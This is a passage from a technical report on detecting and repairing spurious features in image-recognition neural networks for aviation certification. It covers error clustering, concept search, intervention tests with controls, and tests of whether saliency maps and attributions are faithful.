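where Hₐ and H_b are the two heat maps and the sum runs over all their entries. Starting with every image in its own group, the program repeatedly merges the closest groups. It then keeps the layer whose groups are tightest.

One of IEE's networks determines where a driver is looking. It was wrong on 5,371 of 132,630 simulated test images, and HUDD sorted these errors into 16 groups. An engineer who looks at five images per group sees 80, or 1.5% of the errors. In some groups the eyelid nearly hid the pupil. In another the driver looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no output.

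A second network estimated the position of the driver's head. The researchers had listed risky conditions in advance, such as extreme head angles, and 15 of the 17 groups matched conditions on it. The other two groups showed faces with visible white teeth, a feature absent from the training images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, describes how engineers then use their domain knowledge to judge how likely each group's conditions are, how dangerous the failure would be, and what countermeasures exist.

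HUDD is good at finding conditions missing from the training data, as with the teeth. It is much weaker at finding residual bias, because a spurious feature that leads to the right answer on every test image produces no errors to group. An applicant searching for such features should also group the explanations of correct outputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

### Faults inherited from a pre-trained model

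Developers often adapt to their own task a general-purpose model that someone else trained on unlabelled images. Valentin and colleagues' best runway network began as such a model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal publication 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found that these models can rely on spurious features even before developers adapt them.

A model of this kind represents images so that related ones lie close together. It outputs no label, such as "truck", for a heat map to explain, so the researchers explained the similarity between images instead. They divided the similarity score of two images among pairs of regions, one region from each image. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, two photographs of garbage trucks scored as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers inserted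 a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of a conventionally trained network fell by only 0.6 points. In a medical version of CLIP, similarity scores also depended partly on text printed on the X-rays.

Their factory example is closer to the work of an aviation applicant. In it, a detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of sound products and reports a defect if the difference is large. Across five kinds of product, it missed 4% of defective items. The explanations showed that part of the difference score came from very fine detail all over the image, including irrelevant background. The researchers then replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with one that smooths the transitions between pixels. This improved the image quality, but the detector then missed 26% of defective items.

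An aircraft manufacturer could easily make such a change while converting a model for the onboard computer. Comparing the converted model's outputs with the original's would reveal the change only if the applicant tests the whole chain from the camera onwards. If both versions receive images that have already been shrunk, their outputs will match.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the learning method than to the data. An applicant that uses a pre-trained model may therefore be unable to prevent them by checking its own images.

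### Searching a model's components by name

Heat maps show where a model responds, and someone still has to work out what is there. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated much of this work. For each neuron, their program collects the image regions that activate it most strongly. It passes them to a CLIP-type model, which converts both pictures and text into vectors so that matching ones point in similar directions. The average of the picture vectors, v, describes the neuron. A developer can type "watermark", which becomes the vector t, and rank all the neurons by

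s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

For an audit, the developer writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and the program compares each neuron with both. A person inspects the neurons that match neither list. The program also calculates how much each neuron contributes to the outputs, since a network may recognise a spurious concept, such as a watermark, without using it.

The researchers applied this to the class "ox" in a widely used image classifier. The concepts they considered valid included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Neurons that at first matched nothing turned out to respond to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, because many of the training photographs showed farmers in India with their animals. The neurons for palm trees, people and carts all contributed to the output "ox".

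The researchers generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. When each picture contained only one feature, the classifier's score for "ox" separated real oxen from the generated pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When the pictures combined a person, a cart and palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them. A developer who tested each feature alone might therefore have dismissed all three. In an audit of 26 further classes, spurious or background features contributed in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

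The names come from a second neural network, which may have faults of its own. Kauffmann and colleagues found that the original CLIP relies too heavily on text. Dreyer and colleagues used a different version, but a naming model with the same weakness might name a neuron after the captions in its pictures. An expert can check for this by looking at the pictures. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and an average vector describes none of them well.

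Alavi's system automates the expert's part. One model captions images that were difficult for a classifier and images that were easy for it, and a language model turns the differences between the two groups into hypotheses about spurious features. When the system also generated its own test images, the corrected classifiers beat ordinarily trained ones on five of six benchmarks, but did worse than classifiers corrected with exact edits.

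### The runway network

Valentin and colleagues' study of a runway network is the closest published example of the search EASA has in mind, and it covers roughly the first four steps.

The network divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches and describes each patch by a list of 384 numbers. The researchers approximated each list as a combination of at most eight elements from their dictionary of 512 patterns. These combinations reproduced over 90% of the variation in the lists. A spurious feature could still lie in the remainder, which the analysis does not cover.

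To sort the elements into content and style, they compared the share of patches in which each element was active in the four image sources, using the coefficient of variation,

CV = standard deviation of the four shares / mean of the four shares

An element active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches has a CV of 0.07, while one active in 2%, 3%, 5% and 30% has the same mean but a CV of 1.16. The half of the elements with the lower CVs counted as content. In a check of selected elements, the most active patches fitted these labels.

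The researchers concede that the criterion would miss a spurious feature common to all four sources, such as clear skies. If every source shows runways in good visibility, an element that responds to a crisp horizon will be active at similar rates in all four and count as content. The more the network relies on that element, the better its content share looks. Horizon lines did count as content in this study, and a network that needs them could make errors in haze or among mountains.

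The training images include an artificial feature of this kind. Many airports have parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the top left corner to indicate which runway the network should find. They left that patch out of the dictionary because the square appears in images from all four sources, so an element for it could have been mistaken for content.

The criterion can also wrongly classify a good feature as style. If one source contains more airports with a particular kind of threshold marking, an element for that marking will have a high CV and count as style. Adding a fifth image source would not help with the first problem if it also showed clear skies. The applicant would need images that differ in the suspected feature, such as camera footage from approaches in haze, and would therefore have to suspect that feature first. The researchers propose a formal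 specification of which elements should count as content, which would amount to the list of permitted features in step 1.

The 82% share of content in the final layer also needs careful reading. For each runway corner k, this layer calculates a score w_k · z_p for every patch and converts the scores into weights α_pk that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the patch centres c_p:

corner k = Σ_p α_pk c_p

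The researchers scored their reliance on element j as

‖W d_j‖ × average of |x_j|

where d_j is the element, x_j is its strength in a patch, and W contains the four vectors w_k. However, the conversion into weights depends only on differences between patches. Suppose a style element for a greenish tint is equally strong in every patch. It adds the same amount to every score, so the corner does not move, yet its reliance score may be large. An element that appears only beside the runway could shift the corner by several pixels with a much smaller score. The final layer's reliance on style could therefore matter less than 18% suggests, or considerably more.

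The applicant could settle this by subtracting one element from every patch, replacing z_p with z_p − x_j d_j, and measuring how far the corners move in pixels. Subtracting a random element of the same strength would serve as a control. Valentin and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

They also built a monitor that checks during flight whether the network has found enough of the structure it relies on. Let a_j be 1 if element j is active in the image and 0 otherwise. The monitor calculates

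probability that the output is usable = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore starts out doubtful, and each active element can only raise its estimate. A penalty on the size of the β_j removed most of the elements, leaving 34 of the 512, of which about 78% were content. With these, the monitor had an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 0.96.

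This figure comes from an easy test. The positive examples were image crops that contained the runway, and the negative examples were crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test did not include a straight canal, a worn runway or heavy haze. Because both kinds of crop came from the same images, style elements could do little to separate them, which may partly explain why so few were selected. The monitor also has the same weakness as the dictionary it uses. If the network relies on a spurious feature that all four sources share, the monitor may treat that feature as evidence that the output is usable.

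### Testing a suspicion by intervention

An intervention test changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed and measures how the output changes. It needs a control, because editing an image can affect the model's output no matter what the edit removes.

Suppose a search suggests that a taxiway detector relies on the glow of work lights. The company takes 2,000 test images, half of them with an obstacle. Glow appears in 960 of the images with obstacles and 40 of those without. In each of these 1,000 images, an editing program replaces the glow on the pavement with unlit pavement. As a control, the program replaces a random area of the same size in the same way in a separate copy of each original image.

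| Version of the images | Obstacles detected, of 1,000 | Clear images correct, of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 960 | 960 | 96% |
| Random area replaced | 940 | 960 | 95% |
| Glow replaced | 240 | 980 | 61% |

Editing as such costs about one percentage point, so the glow accounts for the other 34. Chance is an unlikely explanation. In 700 images the detector was right after the control edit and wrong after the removal of the glow, and in 20 it was the other way round. The standard error of the difference is

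√(720 − 680² / 2,000) / 2,000

or about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32 to 36 points.

The 61% accuracy understates the danger, because the share of missed obstacles rises from 4% to 76%. A detector that relied only on the glow would have missed every obstacle, so this one also uses the obstacles themselves to some extent.

Even a good detector would miss the crates if removing the work lights' glow from the images also darkened the crates. The company can test for this by adding the glow to images of clear, unlit pavement. If the detector then reports obstacles, poor visibility cannot be the reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both removing and adding the source tag. Cutting it out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag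 hardly changed the neural network's output for the horse photographs.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) shows why the control matters. In ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Saliency maps suggested that a standard network used the watermark. When the researchers added a similar one to all the validation images, the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the watermark, because covering part of a picture should not make cartons easier to recognise. But the average probability of "carton" across all images rose by only 7.6 points, so mistaking other objects for cartons seems to explain only part of the 26.7-point fall. The text may have caused some of the rest by obscuring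 the picture. An equally prominent overlay of random strokes would have helped to separate the two effects.

Alavi recommends that the control use the same operation as the test, for example swapping one background for another of the same type. In the taxiway images, the program could replace one glow with another. If accuracy also fell then, the editing itself would be the cause.

Edits can also damage the feature that the model is supposed to use. If one edit in twenty erases the crate along with the glow, the detector correctly reports clear pavement, but the test counts this as an error. Up to five percentage points of the drop in accuracy on obstacle images would then be unrelated to the glow. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the edited images by eye.

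### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to change the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists three ways: filtering the images, masking the spurious feature, and adding examples that break its connection with the answer. Suppose the taxiway company has 10,000 training images in the same proportions as its test set, with 4,800 lit obstacles, 200 unlit obstacles, 200 lit clear scenes and 4,800 unlit clear scenes. To balance them by filtering, it would have to discard all but 200 of each kind, or 92% of its data. To balance them by adding images, it would need 4,600 more unlit obstacles and 4,600 more lit clear scenes.

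Removing the parts of a network responsible for using an unwanted feature takes less work than retraining, but the results are mixed. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects skin cancer and found that it relied on plasters, rulers and reddened skin. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its next-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, so a test on those images alone would have suggested that the repair had worked. But when they added a red tint to the images, accuracy on the harmless cases still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining with artificial plasters, rulers and tints added at random greatly reduced the network's dependence on these features.

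Kauffmann and colleagues had more success. They removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. For the factory detector, they blurred the images slightly before analysis, which restored nearly all the lost performance. An early layer may be a better place to intervene because the network has not yet spread the information over many neurons, but the two studies also used different networks and tasks.

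Some developers rely on regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages a model from depending heavily on particular inputs. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested this on artificial data with known true relationships and found that three common penalties increased the model's dependence on the spurious feature.

Another option is to retrain the model on images that resemble earlier errors. HUDD selects such images, and networks retrained on them gained between 0.3 and 30 points of accuracy. However, methods that chose new images without using HUDD's groups came within about two points of it in every case, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

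An applicant might skip the search and instead store the right answer for every known error. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to simplified collision-avoidance systems. A neural network reproduces at least 97% of a large table of advisories, and a smaller table holds the entries it gets wrong. Together they are correct at every point of the original table. This works because the system has only a few inputs, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, and someone has already calculated the right advisory for each combination. It would not work for a model that takes camera images as input, because nobody can list all possible images.

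### When one repair strengthens another dependence

Li and colleagues built a set of car images with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object. City cars usually appeared against a city background and beside an object such as a fire hydrant, while country cars usually appeared against a country background and beside an object such as a cow. Each feature matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. The researchers tried many existing correction methods and found that reducing a model's reliance on one feature often increased its reliance on the other.

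Alavi explains how this can happen in a simplified linear model, where each feature adds to the right answer's score if it agrees with that answer and subtracts if it disagrees. Suppose staff also put traffic cones around the staged obstacles on the taxiway, and the object has a strength of 2, the glow 1.5 and the cones 2.5. The detector reports an obstacle if the total is above zero, and a missing cue subtracts its strength from the total.

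| Image with an obstacle | Before repair | Glow corrected | Cones corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow and cones | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Glow, no cones | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| No glow, cones | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

After the company corrects for the glow, the detector misses lit obstacles without cones, which it used to find because the glow compensated for the missing cones. The worst case has still improved, from −2 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model correcting another feature never lowers the accuracy on the worst group. Correcting for the cones alone would have been enough, because the object would then outweigh the glow, so the company should start with the strongest spurious feature. Deep networks that Alavi trained on synthetic and real images changed in the directions the model predicts.

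Dependence on the cones does not grow in this example, but it may in a retrained network. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on images with both a spurious background and a spurious watermark relied less on the background than a model trained with only the spurious background. Removing the watermark could then make the model rely more on the background again.

Companies that retrain on edited images also have to keep faulty edits rare, because an edit that erases the crate but keeps the label "obstacle" teaches the model to ignore crates. Let the proper feature agree with the label in a share p of the training images, and let one uncorrected spurious feature agree in a share ρ. In Alavi's model, every combination of cues comes out right only if the share of faulty edits stays below

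(p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

When p is 0.96 and ρ is 0.90, the limit is about 6.5%. It rises to 50% once the company has corrected every spurious feature.

### Verifying the repaired model

After a repair, the applicant has to repeat the performance tests and the intervention test that revealed the fault. Because a repair can make the model depend more on another feature, the applicant should also repeat the tests for features that seemed harmless before. Li and colleagues report separate results for images that lack one cue, the other, or both, because a single figure for the worst group would not show that the model had come to depend less on one cue and more on the other.

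The evidence also has to be independent of the repair. If the company retrained the detector on images from one editing program, the detector may have learned to recognise traces of that program, in which case it would pass a test made with the same program. Images edited by a different method, or a few hundred photographs of unlit crates, would be a fairer test.

Alavi derives a limit on the repaired model's error rate that takes faulty edits into account. On images like the edited ones, the error rate is at most

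e + s + (c + s) / (1 − d)

where e is the error rate on ordinary test images, c is the share of edits that change the output, d is an upper limit on the share of faulty edits, which comes from a manual check, and s allows for sampling error. Suppose the detector errs on 4% of 10,000 ordinary images, its output changes in 3% of 10,000 edited ones, and the manual check puts faulty edits at no more than 10%. At 95% confidence s is about 1.4%, so the limit is about 10%. It holds only if the edits that pass the check are typical of all the images, and if the images and the manual check played no part in the search. It does not cover features that nobody edited.

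The applicant also needs a rule for when to stop searching. Stopping once no single edit changes an answer can be too early. Suppose the object adds 3 to the detector's score, and the glow and cones each add 2 when present and subtract 2 when absent. Removing either cue from an image with both lowers the score from 7 to 3, and the detector still finds the obstacle. Removing both lowers it to −1, and the detector misses the obstacle. Alavi's rule is to continue until no edit moves the score by more than the control edits do, which would reveal both cues in this example.

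## Testing whether the explanation can be trusted

The search for spurious features fails if the explanations do not show what the model relies on. Suppose a taxiway detector relies on the glow of work lights, but its heat maps mark the outlines of crates. Nobody will suspect the glow, so nobody will test it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map can easily look right for the wrong reason. The paper compared heat maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. The edge detector has no access to any model, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps and marked features that a person would expect a classifier to use. Crates and runways have sharp edges, so an engineer who hopes that a model uses them could take an edge map as confirmation.

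### Plausible, stable, useful and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. The edge map is plausible but cannot be faithful, because it would be the same for every model. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, if a detector has learned to use the overall sharpness of the image, a faithful map would spread over the whole image and might look like a malfunction.

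An explanation is stable if it changes little when something unimportant changes, such as the sample of data behind it. Stability is easy to measure, but it is often overrated because a stable explanation can be consistently wrong. When Priyadershi and colleagues fitted their causal model of a driving system to ten different splits of the data, the graph had about seven arrows on average, and six of them appeared every time. But the graph also wrongly left out the same four disturbances every time.

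An explanation is useful if it helps a person make a better decision. A printout of all of a model's weights is faithful to the model, but it would not help a certifier decide whether the model is safe.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with, so the available tests are indirect. Most are designed to detect unintentional errors, but people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

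### Randomising the weights and the labels

The 2018 tests are based on the idea that an explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In the first test, the researchers computed heat maps for a trained network, then replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They repeated this one layer at a time, moving towards the input, until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals, for example by checking whether the pixels still had the same order of importance.

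The second test randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels had no connection with the images, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If its heat maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heat maps cannot show what the correctly trained network learned about the connection between images and labels.

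Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the actual image x, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two:

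score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

After randomisation, the signs of the scores bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture because of the multiplication. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero regardless of the model, so a white digit on a black background leaves its shape in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues warn that when a network has been trained on random labels, an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

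Passing these tests is only weak evidence that an explanation can be trusted. A program that used the weights to generate a random pattern of dots would pass the first test, because changing the weights would change the pattern.

Failing the weight test may also be weaker evidence against a method than the 2018 study suggested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps of a random network and a trained one may both mark the object because there is nothing else to mark. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did ordinary gradients, because the maps marked the object that determined the answer and differed visibly from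 those of a random network. An applicant can use this design for a runway detector, where an image with a runway and a parallel road would make a harder test than one with a runway in an empty field.

The weight test remains in use for newer kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects, a task closer to runway detection than classifying whole images is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the layer-by-layer version on a network that processes images in patches. After randomisation, the ranking of pixels by importance in its maps had little in common with the original ranking, but the maps were more similar when compared by Pearson correlation. A test report should therefore name the similarity measure as well as the result.

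The same reasoning applies to dictionary learning, which Valentin and colleagues used to sort the patterns in a runway network into content and style. An engineer can usually name a pattern by looking at the image patches where it is strongest, but this mainly tests whether the explanation is plausible. The applicant could build a second dictionary from a network with random weights and sort it by the same rule. If about 80% of that network's reliance was also on content, the figure would reflect the images and the sorting rule more than what the real network had learned. The two trained runway networks give some reason to check, since they had nearly the same split but very different errors.

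### Deleting the highest-ranked features

A deletion test checks an explanation against the model's own output. The tester removes parts of the image one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring part, and records the output after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall faster than when the tester removes parts at random.

Suppose a detector's average alarm score on images with an obstacle is 8. The tester blanks out the 10 of 100 regions that the explanation ranks highest, and the average falls to 3. Blanking out 10 random regions lowers it only to 7. The explanation has therefore found regions that matter to the detector.

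The result depends on what the tester puts in the gaps. A grey rectangle on a taxiway can look like a crate, so the score might stay at 7 with grey filling but fall to 3 with copied pavement. One remedy is to remove the same regions from the training images and retrain the model, so that the gaps are no longer unusual. But the retrained model is not the one the applicant wants approved.

Redundant features distort deletion tests too, as they do tests that edit one feature at a time. A map that correctly marks both the glow and a traffic cone may look wrong until both are deleted. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues described deletion as the dominant way of evaluating explanations, but they cited work by Tomsett and colleagues in which such tests ranked explanation methods inconsistently.

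### Planting a known bias

When there is no correct explanation to compare against, a tester can build a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only the sky or bamboo, with no animal, the network gave the label paired with that background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the background.

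The researchers applied 15 attribution methods to this network and compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the background. They used a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. With a second reference map, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The researchers count this as success, but the second comparison is generous because they made that reference partly from each method's own map of the background without the animal.

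The methods did badly at finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer looking at the maps would be unlikely to spot the bad labels.

In another experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw the model's answers and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.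 Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. A model with a residual bias usually gives right answers on the test images, so a certifier would not have wrong answers to go on.

Testers can also use planted faults to check other tests. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes trend tests, which check whether an explanation changes in step with a gradual change that the tester controls. On a model with a planted correlation, a smoothed version of integrated gradients exposed the fault better than the plain version, and it had also done better in the trend tests. Because the two tests are built on different principles, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

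### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the fault and compared the maps with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the fault is unknown. This case matters most for EASA's goal of detecting residual bias, because the applicant does not know what fault to look for.

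They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in knees, and to name dog breeds. In some training sets they added a spurious feature to every image of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the feature, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the feature, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three features.

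When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the heat maps did mark it, but they often marked it for normal networks too. The table shows how similar each method's map is to an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
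| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. An engineer who saw either map would probably have concluded that the network used the tag, and would have been wrong about the one that ignored it.

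The blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even though the researchers knew where to look. This is worrying because a real bias can be similarly spread over the image, like the hospital cues in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, and a heat map can't show that well.

To test the case where the fault is unknown, the researchers compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the spurious feature. If the maps are alike, an engineer could not detect the fault from them. With guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the methods do not give a warning. With the other three methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with one trained network has no normal network to compare it with, and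 a difference between two maps does not show that a network relies on a hospital tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown spurious features. It proposes a way to compare how well all types do this. Both sides could be right, because a program may be able to use a difference that a person would not notice.

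Concept tests and rankings of training images had similar limits. TCAV, the concept test, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It gave no false positives for the normal networks. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish a spurious network's scores from a normal network's. The ranking method orders training images by how much each influenced the model's error on a given input. It revealed the spurious features only if the engineer chose an input that contained one.

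Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models with and without explanations. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings for the model with a spurious feature, where 5 means "definitely" recommend:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
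| Answers only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Even without a warning, explanations lowered the rating by a point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. The only participants who rejected the model were those who had been warned and saw concept tests. They had been told what kind of thing to look for and had a score for it.

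### Using explanations to form hypotheses

The best reply to these results is that an engineer can use an explanation without believing it, by treating it as a source of suspicions and checking each one with an intervention test. A false alarm then wastes only some computing time. If a search produces twenty suspicions and seventeen are wrong, the tests will rule out most of the seventeen.

The 2022 study's test for unknown faults was also harder than a real search in one respect, because it used only images without the spurious feature. An applicant's own images usually contain the feature. For example, half of the taxiway company's images have the glow. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tags and the padding, which nobody had suspected, by grouping heat maps from many images.

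This reply deals with false alarms but not with misses. If no explanation points to the blur, nobody will run an intervention test on it. The planted features were also strong, switching at least 85% of the answers. A real model might use a spurious feature only on images that are difficult for it, which would be harder to detect.

An applicant can estimate how often its search misses faults by planting some in copies of the model. One team trains copies with hidden faults of various kinds and strengths, along with some sound copies. A second team runs the search without knowing which copies are faulty. If the second team finds all of ten planted faults, the applicant can state with 95% confidence that the search finds more than about 74% of faults of that kind, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. To support a figure of 90%, the team would have to find 29 out of 29. The results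 on the sound copies show how often the search raises false alarms. The estimated detection rate applies only to faults similar to those the first team thought to plant.

### When methods disagree

An engineer can also run several methods on the same image and compare the results. This takes little effort, but the outcome is hard to interpret. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as happened with the glow's Shapley value and the effect of removing the glow.

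Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, roughly multiply the gradient by the input, so if they all mark the same pixels, the engineer learns little more than from one of them.

The best explanation method differs from test to test. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests of 2018, passed the revised test of 2021, and in 2022 was the best of four methods at marking a known tag, though it was also among the most prone to false alarms. Applicants therefore cannot choose a method from a published ranking. They have to test it on their own kind of model, with the kind of fault they are looking for.

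### What attributions cannot settle

The two taxiway detectors, one safe and one dangerous, had identical Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

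A model with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose a detector's alarm score f depends only on the brightness of the pavement, from 0 (black) to 1. The pavement in the image has a brightness of 0.6, and the baseline is black. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.6) − f(0), regardless of the detector's scores at other brightnesses.

Detector A's score rises from 0 to 3 between brightness 0.1 and 0.3 and then stays at 3. Detector B's score stays at 0 until brightness 0.45 and then climbs, passing 1 at 0.5, 3 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.7. Both detectors get an attribution of 3. If the alarm goes off above a score of 2.5 and a cloud dims the pavement to brightness 0.5, only detector A still raises the alarm.

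The theorem concerns a user who wants to tell two kinds of behaviour near an input apart, such as "the output reacts to this feature" and "it does not". The user may apply any rule to the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none, each for the least favourable model. Then

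specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves the same. A rule that always catches detectors like B must therefore wrongly accuse some detector like A.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to show either behaviour near the input and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions give the right answer for linear models.

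Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also fail outside the theorem's worst case, which matters because training may never produce models that awkward. For the simple family of formulas axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they show that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and checked the attributions against the networks' responses to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

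The image experiments count less against attributions than they seem to, because they treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels per image. A certifier does not care whether a detector reacts to one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how often attributions mislead about something as large as a glow or a runway marking.

The user can still answer the question in two ways. For a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable, because it measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times on altered inputs. For example, the user may want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, the researchers' formula gives n random trials a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of finding such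 a reaction, so five trials give a 92% chance.

The number of runs needed grows rapidly when many features can change together. For ten pixels, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. At the same rate of growth, twenty pixels would need about 200 million. An intervention test avoids this because the engineer has already decided to treat the glow as one feature and switch it on or off. An explanation that suggests the glow as a candidate therefore saves a great deal of work, even if its scores prove nothing.

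A second impossibility result concerns features that nearly always occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose work lights and traffic cones appear in almost all the same images, and the company trains the detector twice. The two versions are equally accurate, but one relies more on the lights and the other on the cones. A faithful ranking has to change between versions, so it is not stable, and a ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them. Calling the features tied avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete.

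This has fairly little practical effect for a certifier, because the applicant wants approval for one frozen set of weights. The ranking should be faithful to those weights, and it is not a defect if retraining produces a different ranking. But a retrained model needs a new explanation, even if the data and accuracy have not changed.

### Explanations with a proof

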